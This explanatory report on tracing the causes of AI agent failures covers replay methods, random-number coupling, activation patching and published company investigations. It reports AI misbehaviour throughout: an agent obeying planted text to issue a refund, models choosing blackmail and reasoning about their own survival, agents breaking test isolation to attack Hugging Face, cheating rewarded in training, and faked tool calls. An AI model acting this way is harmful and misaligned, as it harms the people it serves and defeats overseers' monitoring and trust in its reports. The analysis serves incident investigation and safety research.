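A *coupling* is the rule that links the random draw in the actual run to the draw in the run that might have happened instead. In the failed run, the number drawn was below 0.5. Under the monotone coupling, four fifths of the numbers below 0.5 would also have led to a refund with the old prompt, compared with none under the opposed coupling.

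Each row produces the same replay data, with refunds in half the unchanged runs and in 40% of the runs with the old prompt.

### What fresh-noise replay measures

With the contrast in place, the share of fresh-noise replays that end without a refund is 1 − q. This is the weak probability of necessity that Laurentino and colleagues tried. It equals PN only if the random draw in the original run is independent of what would have happened under the contrast, as in the middle row of the table.

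That assumption is strange when applied to a single occasion. If the investigator had changed nothing, the refund would still have gone out, so the PN of "nothing" should be 0. Fresh-noise replay instead gives 1 − p, or 0.5 in this example, because half the unchanged replays don't issue the refund. Any irrelevant edit, such as an extra comma in the prompt, gets the same 0.5.

The number is defensible, because a slightly different prompt might have meant a new random draw with a 50% chance of ending well. But by that reasoning, nearly everything before the draw, including the comma, counts as a fairly strong cause.

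We can correct for luck by comparing these replays with unchanged ones. The failure is absent from a fraction 1 − q of the replays with the contrast and 1 − p of the unchanged replays, so the difference is p − q. Dividing by p gives the lower bound on PN, which is 0 for the comma. Readers need p to interpret a fresh-noise result, so a report that omits it is incomplete.

### When the ranking survives

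A ranking needs less than exact values. If every candidate comes from the same failed conversation, they all share the same p. If the same kind of coupling also applies to all of them, the candidate with the lowest q always has the highest PN, or ties for it:

- **Monotone:** PN = 1 − q/p, which falls as q rises.
- **Independent:** PN = 1 − q, which also falls.
- **Opposed:** PN = min(1, (1 − q)/p), which stays at 1 until q exceeds 1 − p and then falls.

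The ranking can reverse if the coupling differs between candidates, which can happen even when the software always picks words the same way. Suppose the system prompt makes the agent answer "Should we refund this order?" before it acts, and the agent answers yes half the time. The software writes "yes" whenever its random number is below the probability of "yes". The investigator tests two other prompts.

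| Contrast | Chance of "yes" | Contrast failure rate (q) | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, with a stricter policy | 40% | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| "Should we refuse this refund?" | 55% | 0.45 | 1.0 |

In the failed run the agent answered yes, so the number was below 0.5. With the stricter policy, it would still have answered yes for four fifths of the numbers below 0.5. With the reversed question, it would have answered yes for all of them, but yes would have meant no refund. The reversed question therefore has the higher PN, even though it also has the higher failure rate.

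This case is artificial, but prompts do change the wording and order of what an agent writes, and the same random draw can then produce the opposite outcome.

Sometimes the replays determine the order of two candidates under any coupling. Suppose the failure recurs in 90% of replays, one candidate has a q of 0.10 and another has a q of 0.60. The first has a PN of at least 0.89, and the second has a PN of at most 0.44. The replays can't determine the order this way if the failure recurs in half of them or fewer, because the upper bound on PN is then 1 for every contrast that fails no more often than the original, so the intervals always overlap.

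### Ranking the causes of the refund

The figures in this example are invented. An investigator replays the failed conversation 200 times unchanged and 200 times with each of three contrasts. She uses a mock payment tool and draws new random numbers for each replay. The agent pays out in 80 of the unchanged replays, so p is 0.40.

| Contrast | Refunds in 200 replays | q | Lower bound on PN | 95% interval for the lower bound | 1 − q |
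|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text removed | 2 | 0.01 | 0.975 | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Old prompt | 30 | 0.15 | 0.625 | 0.46 to 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Old model | 60 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.02 to 0.43 | 0.70 |

The upper bound is 1 for all three. The planted text ranks first, the prompt change second and the model change third, provided the same kind of coupling applies to each.

Without that condition, the planted text was still almost certainly necessary, since its PN is at least 0.975 (or 0.90, allowing for sampling error) whatever the coupling. But the new model's PN could be anything from 0.25 to 1. The new model might have contributed little to this refund, or the old model might have refused this time even though it generally pays out almost as often as the new one.

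The last column makes the three candidates look more alike than they are. The new model scores 0.70, but even an extra comma would score 0.60.

All three lower bounds use the same 80 refunds, so sampling error in p moves them all in the same direction and doesn't change their order. The order depends on how the contrasts differ from one another. The old prompt and the old model differ by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 23 points. With only 20 replays each, the investigator would expect three refunds from one and six from the other, a gap that chance could easily produce.

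### A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs

Two hundred replays are too few to study a rare failure. If a conversation goes wrong once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing the failure again in n replays is 1 − 0.9999<sup>n</sup>. That is 2% for 200 replays and 63% for 10,000. It reaches 95% at about 30,000 replays, where the investigator should still expect only three failures. To collect 80 failures, as in the refund example, she would need about 800,000 replays.

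The contrast is just as hard to test. If she replays it 30,000 times and sees no failures, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. That equals the original rate, so she couldn't rule out a lower bound of 0.

She should first check that the failure is rare in replays of this conversation. A refund that occurs in one of every 10,000 of the company's conversations may recur in 40% of replays of the conversation that contained a planted instruction. If the refund is rare there too, she can restart from a later step, after the agent has done something unusual and the refund has become likely. This takes far fewer replays, but it can only test causes that act after the restart.

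### Reusing the original luck

If the company kept its random numbers, the investigator can use shared-noise replay, also known as *common random numbers*. In September 2026, Mahale compared it with fresh-noise replay on a made-up four-step run in which he had planted the causes. Each step produces a 0 or a 1. The outcome is a score between 0 and 1, to which the retrieval and the tool call each contribute half. In the recorded run, both produced a 1, so the score was 1.

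| Step | How it works | Effect with fresh noise | Effect with shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert step | A coin toss that influences nothing | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | A coin toss | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Inert step | A coin toss that influences nothing | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | Copies the retrieval 90% of the time, otherwise does the opposite | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh noise, the opening coin toss gets the same effect as the decisive retrieval, just as the harmless order lookup seemed to matter as much as the decision to refund. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain, so more replays wouldn't help. With shared noise, the retrieval comes out as it did originally, so the inert steps get an effect of exactly zero.

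The reverse doesn't hold, because a decisive step can also get zero. In about one run in ten, the tool call is 0 if the retrieval is 1, and 1 if the retrieval is 0. The score is one half either way, so changing the retrieval doesn't change the score. But if the tool call is held at its original value, redrawing the retrieval moves the average score by 0.25.

This zero is the correct answer to the "but for" question, since the score on that occasion would have been the same. But it doesn't mean that the retrieval did nothing. Mahale chose equal weights as the worst case for his method, and the exact zeros disappeared with the five unequal weightings he tried.

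An effect of zero can also mean that no different action was tested. If a step always produces the same action from the same text, redrawing it repeats that action and the measured effect is zero, however important the action was. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differed from the original.

The choice of noise also affects which step gets the blame. Mahale applied two selection rules to 60 runs of the chain. Shah's latest-step rule chose the tool call every time, while the rule that picks the step with the largest shared-noise effect chose the retrieval in 52 runs. Mahale doesn't consider either rule wrong. Shah's rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, and the shared-noise rule finds the step whose own action made the difference. An incident report that names "the step that caused the failure" should specify which of these it means.

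### Shared luck in working agents

Mahale has not run his comparison on a real agent. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) used shared noise on language models that search Wikipedia to answer questions. They wanted to find out which of an agent's decisions had helped, for use in training. For each decision they tested, they had the agent make a different one, then continued with the original run's random numbers.

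The results were checked on 1,036 decisions, using 128 extra runs per decision to estimate its true average effect. Among decisions that mattered, comparisons with fresh noise showed a helpful decision as harmful, or the reverse, 21.7% of the time, compared with 6.9% with shared noise.

This is good evidence that shared noise measures average effects more efficiently, but not that it gives the right PN. The average effect of a change is the difference between two failure rates, which is the same however the runs are coupled. Surio and colleagues prove that their estimates are correct on average however well or badly the runs are coupled. PN depends on the coupling because it measures how often the two runs in a pair end differently. In Surio and colleagues' training runs, pairs ended the same way 71% of the time with shared noise and 48% in a comparable method with fresh noise.

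Even small software details, such as how random numbers are seeded, can change the PN. When Surio and colleagues gave each random number a key, as Mahale recommends, the correlation between the two outcomes was 0.57, compared with 0.29 when they used a single seed for the whole run. In the example with p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, these correlations would give PNs of about 0.32 and 0.46, respectively.

The correlation also weakens as the two runs diverge, from 0.72 for decisions that barely mattered to 0.21 for those that mattered most. A candidate that greatly changes the agent's behaviour will therefore probably have a shared-noise PN close to 1 − q, the value for independent draws.

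Reusing the random numbers doesn't guarantee the same output if the model's arithmetic varies with the load on the server. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, estimated the effects of single tokens at points where the model was nearly undecided, then repeated the procedure with identical requests and seeds. Between 9% and 23% of the estimates changed sign or moved to or from zero. None did with software that removes the dependence on load. The changes caused by restarting from text largely cancelled out in averages, so they are a bigger problem for claims about one run than for failure rates.

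### How software picks a word

A run involves a separate random draw for every token, and the software needs a rule for turning random numbers into tokens. Several rules give each token exactly the right probability but link the original run to the counterfactual one in different ways.

The simplest sampling method lists the vocabulary in a fixed order and gives each word a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with length equal to the word's probability. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the word whose segment contains that number.

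*Gumbel sampling* gives every word a random number of its own. The software writes the word v with the largest value of

log P(v) + g<sub>v</sub>, where g<sub>v</sub> = −log(−log u<sub>v</sub>)

and u<sub>v</sub> is a random number between 0 and 1. The g values follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, which makes the probabilities come out right. To find out what the agent would have written with a different prompt, one keeps the g values and recomputes P.

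*Maximal coupling* makes the two runs agree as often as possible. The software keeps the original word if it has not become less likely. If it has, the software keeps it with a probability equal to the new probability divided by the old, and otherwise switches to a word that has become more likely. According to *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024), the two words then match with probability 1 − TV, where TV is the *total variation distance*, the share of the probability that has moved from some words to others. Maximal coupling needs both sets of probabilities at once, while Gumbel sampling needs only one set at a time and still produces a match with probability at least (1 − TV) / (1 + TV).

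An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. One word determines the agent's decision. With the current prompt, the probabilities are 0.40 for "refund", 0.20 for "refuse" and 0.40 for "escalate". With the old prompt, they are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The agent wrote "refund". Would it have written "refund" with the old prompt?

| Rule | Runs that agree on the word | PN of the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
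| Fixed order: refund, refuse, escalate | 70% | 0.25 |
| Fixed order: alphabetical | 50% | 0.75 |
| Gumbel sampling | 67% | 0.32 |
| Maximal coupling | 70% | 0.25 |
| Independent draws | 30% | 0.70 |

The two fixed orders differ only in how someone sorted the list, but the new prompt looks like a minor factor under one and the probable cause under the other.

Mahale recommends maximal coupling, partly because fixed orders work badly with large vocabularies. He compared the two in calculations that used artificial probabilities, not a language model's. With a TV of 0.18, maximal coupling always agreed 82% of the time. A fixed order agreed up to 63% of the time with 32 words, but only 0.4% in one case with 100,000 words. High agreement helps reduce noise, but it isn't evidence about what would have happened. For a failure that depends on one word, maximal coupling always gives the lowest PN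 that the failure rates allow, so choosing it favours whoever made the change.

### The case for Gumbel sampling

Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed Gumbel sampling as a causal model in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. They defined a condition called *counterfactual stability* to rule out counterfactuals that seem unreasonable. Under this condition, a change can switch the outcome from A to B only if it multiplies B's probability by more than it multiplies A's. For example, if a change makes "refund" more likely and every other word less likely, an agent that wrote "refund" would still have written it.

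Gumbel sampling always satisfies this condition. With only two possible outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, so PN is exactly 1 − q/p. With three or more, stability does not always determine PN. In the table above, every rule except independent draws satisfies the condition for the probabilities used there, yet their PNs range from 0.25 to 0.75.

Two groups applied the idea to language models in 2024. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, saved the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes little storage. In one test, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, and they asked how the story would have gone if her name had been Maeve. The new version followed the original closely at first, then gave the captain a lost love and a happy ending. Across 4,000 altered answers to ordinary questions,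 reusing the saved random states kept the text closer to the original than drawing new random numbers did.

Ravfogel and colleagues developed a method for cases where nobody saved the noise. For each word in the text, they randomly draw a score for that word and lower scores for every other word the model could have chosen, then subtract the model's own scores. The results are random numbers that could have produced the text. Repeating this gives many possible counterfactuals instead of one.

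They used it to compare a model with an edited version that places the Louvre in Rome. They took sentences in which the original model had put the museum in Paris and asked what the edited model would have written with the same random noise. About 55% of the new sentences said Rome, and the rest still said Paris. In the terms used here, the unedited weights had a PN of roughly 0.55 for the word "Paris", assuming Gumbel sampling. An investigator could compare an old model with a new one in the same way. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) runs Llama models of two sizes on the same noise.

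Treating Gumbel sampling as the truth is open to objection. Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal argue, as Chatzi and colleagues report, that stability suits only some applications and sometimes allows the counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. The guarantee of stability may also fail when a service lets the model choose only among its most likely words, as many do.

Another difficulty is that stability applies to words, while PN is about failures. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that token-level counterfactuals always make the original word more likely than a fresh draw would. But that word may mean something different in its new context. For example, if the question had been reversed to "Should we refuse this refund?", Gumbel sampling would have kept the agent's "yes" and so prevented the refund.

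### Why data can't decide

Even if an investigator replayed the refund a billion times under each prompt, every row of the three-word table would still fit the results. Ravfogel and colleagues accept this and defend Gumbel sampling with "an appeal to precedent", since psychologists and economists have long used similar models of how people choose.

She could read the code instead. If the company kept its software and the random numbers from the run, one replay with the same numbers and the old prompt would show exactly what the program would have written. PN for that run is then either 0 or 1.

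It is less clear whether that answer matters, because it may depend on how an engineer happened to sort a list of words. If a model provider switched from an alphabetical list to Gumbel sampling, no customer would notice, since every word would keep its probability and every failure rate would stay the same. But the new prompt's PN in the three-word example would fall from 0.75 to 0.32.

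## Can causes inside the model be examined?

Replaying the failed conversation can show that the planted instruction was necessary for the refund, but not what happened inside the model that led it to follow the instruction. Examining that requires access to the model's internals, which most people affected by a failure don't have.

### The regulator, the shop and the developer

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations by what the investigator can access. In the refund case, a regulator might only be able to send the agent messages. The shop has its own logs but rents the model. The model's developer has the weights and, if the shop cooperates, the logs too.

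| | Regulator | Shop | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can see of the original run | Messages and replies | Also the system prompt, order notes and tool calls | Also the full reasoning and the internal state |
| Can change in a replay | The customer's message | Also the prompt, notes, tools and filter | Also the weights and the internal state |
| Has left if the model version is withdrawn | A transcript | The logs | Everything, if someone kept the weights |

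Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine an agent that steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer traces the behaviour to poisoned training data. The firm can show that a suspicious document in its search index doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator can show only that the agent behaved badly, and then learns that the developer has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for *model version attestation*, a timestamped record that ties an output to the exact version and settings that produced it.

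Calculating the bounds on the probability of necessity (PN) requires only failure rates, so while the old version is still running, the shop can rank the prompt, the planted text and the tools about as well as the developer can.

Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle for the shop. Many models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, and the agent may have decided on the refund there. Anthropic gives its customers either a summary of this text or nothing, along with an encrypted copy that they send back so the model can continue from it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users see only a summary of the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the raw text is available for gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, but not for its hosted models.

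The encrypted copy also makes it harder to change one thing at a time. Anthropic now rejects a request that returns old reasoning with a different system prompt, tools or messages, unless whoever sends it agrees to have the reasoning removed. So if the shop edits the prompt halfway through the recorded conversation, the model also loses its earlier reasoning. To isolate the effect of the prompt, the shop could remove the reasoning from its unchanged replays too, or restart from the customer's first message and let the model produce new reasoning.

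### Recomputing what the model calculated

Each layer of a language model calculates a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank activations as the most short-lived evidence because the processor may overwrite them within a single request, and they call recovering them "largely aspirational".

A developer who kept the model's weights and the text of the conversation can recalculate the activations. She feeds the whole conversation back into the model, including the agent's own words, and gets the activations at every token in one pass. Sampling determined which words the agent wrote, but the log records those words, so nothing random remains. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often runs three to five times faster than generating the text did.

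Recomputed activations match the originals apart from small numerical errors. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compared the two at the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers by Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 128 largest values in the last layer, 99.5% had the same binary exponent, meaning they were about the same size. Across all 4,096 values, 91% did, because rounding affects small values more. *Mixture-of-experts* models may be harder to reproduce because they send each token through only some of their parts, and the choice of parts can depend on other customers' requests.

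Recomputing activations also takes much less storage than saving them. Saving only the last layer's activations for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B would take 6.7 terabytes. Ong and colleagues instead store a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens, or about 16 kilobytes for a 2,000-token conversation. In their tests, the fingerprint always changed when the model, prompt or numerical precision did, so a developer who had logged it could later check that she had reloaded the right version. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because anyone with the weights can compute one for any text.

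Recomputed activations describe only the run that happened. To find the model's state without the planted instruction, the developer has to delete the instruction and run the model again. The agent wrote its later words in response to that instruction, so the model has to write new ones, which again depend on random draws.

A model's activations also come without an explanation of what they mean. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations of Qwen2.5 7B whether a command was an instruction to follow or data to process. The classifiers worked well even when formatting cues were misleading. Changing the signal they detected never changed which tool the model chose when the change was made in earlier layers, but it did 82–98% of the time in layers 18 to 22 of 28. An investigator who finds a signal in the activations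 therefore still has to change it to learn whether it affected what the model did.

### Replacing one internal state

The usual way to examine causes inside the model is *activation patching*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the general procedure, which for a failure would go as follows.

1. Choose a run that failed and a similar one that ended well.
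2. Save the activations from the run that ended well.
3. Repeat the failed run, but overwrite the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue, and see whether it still fails.
5. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

Patching activations saved from the successful run into the failing run is a "but for" test of one part of the network, with the saved activations as the contrast. Patching the failing run's activations into the successful run tests sufficiency instead. Patching is also a form of *causal mediation analysis*, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. If the planted instruction is still in the text but the patch stops the refund, the instruction must have acted largely through the activations that the patch replaced.

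Yu and colleagues ran both tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions during simulated office work. They paired runs with the same task and the same kind of tool output, where the agent obeyed the planted instruction in one run and ignored it in the other. They then swapped the states at layer 20 for the last token before the agent acted.

- **Necessity:** with the state from a run that resisted, only 15% of the hijacked runs still carried out the attack.
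- **Sufficiency:** with the state from a hijacked run, 65% of the runs that had resisted now carried it out, compared with 6–8% after irrelevant changes.

If the hijacked runs would always have repeated the attack when left alone, the state had a PN of about 0.85. The paper compares the swap with irrelevant changes only in the sufficiency test, so any disturbance might have stopped the attack in some of the hijacked runs. The swap also carries over everything that differed between the two runs, so it doesn't isolate the part of the state that mattered.

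*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer-service agent much like the one in the refund example. The researchers found prompts that Qwen3 4B sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted, then replaced the model's state at layer 24 of 36, at the end of the prompt. The last column applies the earlier bound on PN to their results.

| Replacement state | Runs that resisted | Lower bound on PN |
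|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | – |
| Average of runs that resisted | 93% | 0.84 |
| A run that resisted, with matching content | 87% | 0.70 |
| Average of runs that obeyed | 54% | 0 |
| Random numbers of the same overall size | 15% | 0 |

The state at the end of a prompt is the same in every replay, apart from rounding, so it can't explain why one replay failed and another didn't. It sets the probability of failure, and the random draws determine whether a particular replay fails.

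The failures began before layer 24. Replacing the whole state there reversed 90% of them in the main experiment, but replacing only what either of the layer's two components added reversed 21%, so most of the relevant information had arrived from earlier layers. Wen and colleagues call layer 24 a "leverage point". Its role resembles that of the call to the refund tool, where intervening can also stop a failure that began earlier.

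Patching worked less well under more realistic conditions. On two public collections of attacks with more varied wording, it reversed only about 12% of failures. When the instructions were hidden in retrieved text, it reversed 43%, but patching in random numbers did the same. Wen and colleagues also found weaker effects in reasoning models, mixture-of-experts models and agents that act over several steps. Yu and colleagues tested a different edit, to a single token at layer 24, and it also worked less well in longer runs, leaving 25% of attacks working in one-step runs and 84% in runs of three steps or more. Both groups used benchmark attacks on open-weight models, not failures of a deployed product.

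### Damage and backups

A patch can put the network into a state that it would never reach by itself, and the model may behave oddly for that reason alone. In the table above, inserting random numbers cut the share of runs in which the model resisted from 57% to 15%. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to patch with activations from a real run on a similar prompt, which tends to disturb the model less than zeros or averages do. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of method and measurement can change the conclusion.

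One check on a patching experiment is to confirm that patching nothing reproduces the original result exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use words they have been told to avoid, does this first. Another check is to test patches on harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, as *PatchBench* (2026) does. Many patches that stopped a failure also changed the model's answers to the harmless prompts, even when its scores on general tests barely changed. A patch that stops the improper refund should therefore still let the agent grant a proper one.

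Backup components can cause the opposite problem by hiding a real cause. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a language model uses certain components to supply "Mary". If researchers disable one of these, others that were not doing the job take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the loss. A necessity test would therefore understate what the disabled component normally does, just as removing one of two planted instructions makes that instruction look harmless. Researchers can avoid this by patching a component together with its backups or by testing each component for sufficiency.

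### When analysts disagree

Researchers often want to find a whole *circuit*, the set of connections that together produce a behaviour. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts would find the same circuit. The study used GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, and sentences like the one about John and Mary. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable a connection and how to measure the effect, and used only settings from published software.

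Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU AI Act, describing which layers contributed most and how widely the circuit was spread. Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) described a widely spread circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) described a small circuit in the late layers.

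Agreeing on a single choice wouldn't solve this. Fixing how analysts measure the effect helped most, but 59% of pairs still disagreed. Circuit size accounted for much of the remaining disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, disagreement fell to 27%. Randomly chosen circuits disagreed 38% of the time on the same comparison, so the method does better than chance, but it isn't reliable enough for an official filing.

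The study covers one small model and one task, and searching for a circuit leaves more choices to the analyst than testing one state against a stated contrast. Yu's and Wen's groups used different models, but both found that patches start to work about two thirds of the way through the network. That agreement is encouraging but isn't proof because, as Mahale points out, evidence could be perfectly stable and still track the wrong thing.

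### Resampling the reasoning

An investigator who has the raw chain of thought can test it without looking inside the network. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues did this in *Thought Anchors* (2025) for 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each sentence, they ran the model 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, then compared the final answers. Of the runs from just before it, they counted only those in which the new sentence had a different meaning from the original.

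Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. A method that needs less compute, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer, instead rated the calculations as more important. But a calculation may only carry out a plan the model has already made, much as the refund tool carries out the agent's decision. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in an average solution takes about 14,000 reruns.

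This method can also test whether a model's stated reasons affected what it did. *Thought Branches* (2025) applied a version of it to four reasoning models in a scenario where they could choose blackmail. Some of them wrote about protecting themselves, an apparent motive. Removing those sentences, and resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning, had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. *Thought Branches* concludes that the sentences were mostly rationalisations. That is probably right about the sentences, but a motive could also exist in the model's activations and remain after the words expressing it are deleted.

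*SurvAIval* (2026) found a closer link between reasoning and behaviour in a different set of tests. A separate judge saw self-preservation in 59–73% of episodes where models weighed their own survival and didn't dismiss it, compared with 14–20% where they decided it shouldn't count. This association doesn't show that the reasoning caused the behaviour. The models' replies to people were less informative than their reasoning. In 35 episodes, gpt-oss-120b acted to preserve itself and reasoned mainly about its own survival, but it told the human so in only 17 of them. A model may also take a replay for a test and act differently than it did in the original incident.

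In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), the researchers knew the true cause because they had changed words in the models' answers while the models were still writing them. All 19 models assigned lower probabilities to the text after the change, but almost none reported that anyone had tampered with the answer. Those that mentioned something odd attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

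## How have AI companies investigated real failures?

AI companies have published explanations of several serious failures. In most cases, they changed one part of the system and checked whether the behaviour stopped. This worked well for prompts and serving software, but causes in training have been much harder to establish.

### Three failures in 2025

In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on the social network X. xAI said that a software update had brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. Its engineers changed the instructions piece by piece to see which parts mattered, and named three passages. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering.

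xAI added that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That is right if the contrast is the system before the update, because by xAI's account only the instructions had changed. A more cautious model might still have refused to write the posts under the same instructions, and xAI reported no test of that. It also didn't publish how often Grok failed with and without each passage, so outsiders can't calculate bounds on PN.

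When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI first edited the system prompt, which reduced the problem, and then restored the previous version of the model. The rollback gave strong evidence that the update was responsible, but the update combined several changes to training. OpenAI suspected a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. It published no comparison with a model retrained without the new reward. A successful repair doesn't identify the cause, since editing the prompt had helped even though the prompt wasn't what had changed.

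In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made its model Claude's answers worse. One sent some requests to servers meant for much longer conversations. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a bug in a compiler (the program that translates code into processor instructions), sometimes made the software miss the most probable next token. The faults overlapped and affected different users, so the complaints seemed contradictory.

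Anthropic's engineers fixed or reversed each fault separately. The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools changed the result. The bug had also stayed hidden until the engineers removed a workaround for an earlier problem. Both the bug and the workaround's removal were necessary for the failures, but only the bug needed repair.

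### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the AI agents in the test to work offline and separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these counts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 95% of the agents used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

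In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents. It also examined its safeguards and the models' training.

| Candidate cause | What OpenAI examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Which tasks the agents discussed with one another | 93% came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved |
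| Long working time | Agents with different limits on their reasoning | Agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join in |
| No production prompt or software | A new test with both in place | Attacks on infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 |
| No review of risky actions | Recorded runs, checked by a reviewing model | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions |
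| Training | Records of earlier training runs | Cheating and attempts to get around restrictions became more common |

In the first row, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other task to come up in the agents' messages (there were 198 unsolved tasks and 700 others). If nothing confounded the comparison, the lower bound on PN for a task coming up at all would be 1 − 1/47, or 0.98. But OpenAI didn't choose at random which tasks would be impossible, and the unsolved ones may differ in other ways, such as the kind of software they involve. Unsolved tasks also aren't quite the same as impossible ones, since the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. Repairing some of the impossible tasks and running the agents again would give better evidence.

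The third row comes from an actual experiment. A hundredfold drop in the rate would give the missing prompt and software a joint PN of at least 0.99 in the new test, but OpenAI changed both at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered. The report calls the experiments preliminary and says only that the rate "can" drop this far. It refers to ChatGPT's software in one place and to that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another, and it describes the test subject only as "a model". By 25 July, OpenAI had shut down the research model behind most of the attack, so the retest may have used a different one.

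Checking recorded runs with a reviewing model shows whether it would have raised an alarm, but not whether staff would have acted on it. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. On 27 June, another monitoring tool had alerted staff to similar behaviour in an earlier run of the same test. They investigated and advised that there was no need to stop it. The PN of missing monitoring therefore depends partly on how staff would have responded to another warning.

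To examine the role of training, OpenAI reviewed millions of runs. It found cases in which a model was rewarded after cheating, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one training run. OpenAI believes this communication spread from training that rewarded models for cooperating through an official tool. This is plausible, but many things change in a model over a training run, and the rise alone doesn't show which of them caused it. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the cooperation tasks or without the tasks that had rewarded cheating.

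### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them investigate on its premises but did not pay them. They agreed on seven questions. Six were about what had happened, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they hid their actions. Only the seventh, which OpenAI had requested, was about a cause, namely whether the test itself had contributed.

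The investigators concluded that it had. Impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and large budgets gave some of them days to do so. The investigators based this on what the agents did and wrote, without rerunning them under other conditions. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators couldn't pursue this.

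The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

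The extra visits gave the investigators much more complete records. The first 285 or so transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its sender. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and the probable sender of six more, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity.

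The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from clues such as clock readings. When they tested this method against known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error that large could make an effect appear to come before its cause.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, also contained tool calls that agents had deliberately faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. Faked calls are a problem for every method that starts from an agent's trajectory, because a replay from a faked tool result would reproduce events that never happened, and comparing the replay with the log wouldn't reveal the fake.

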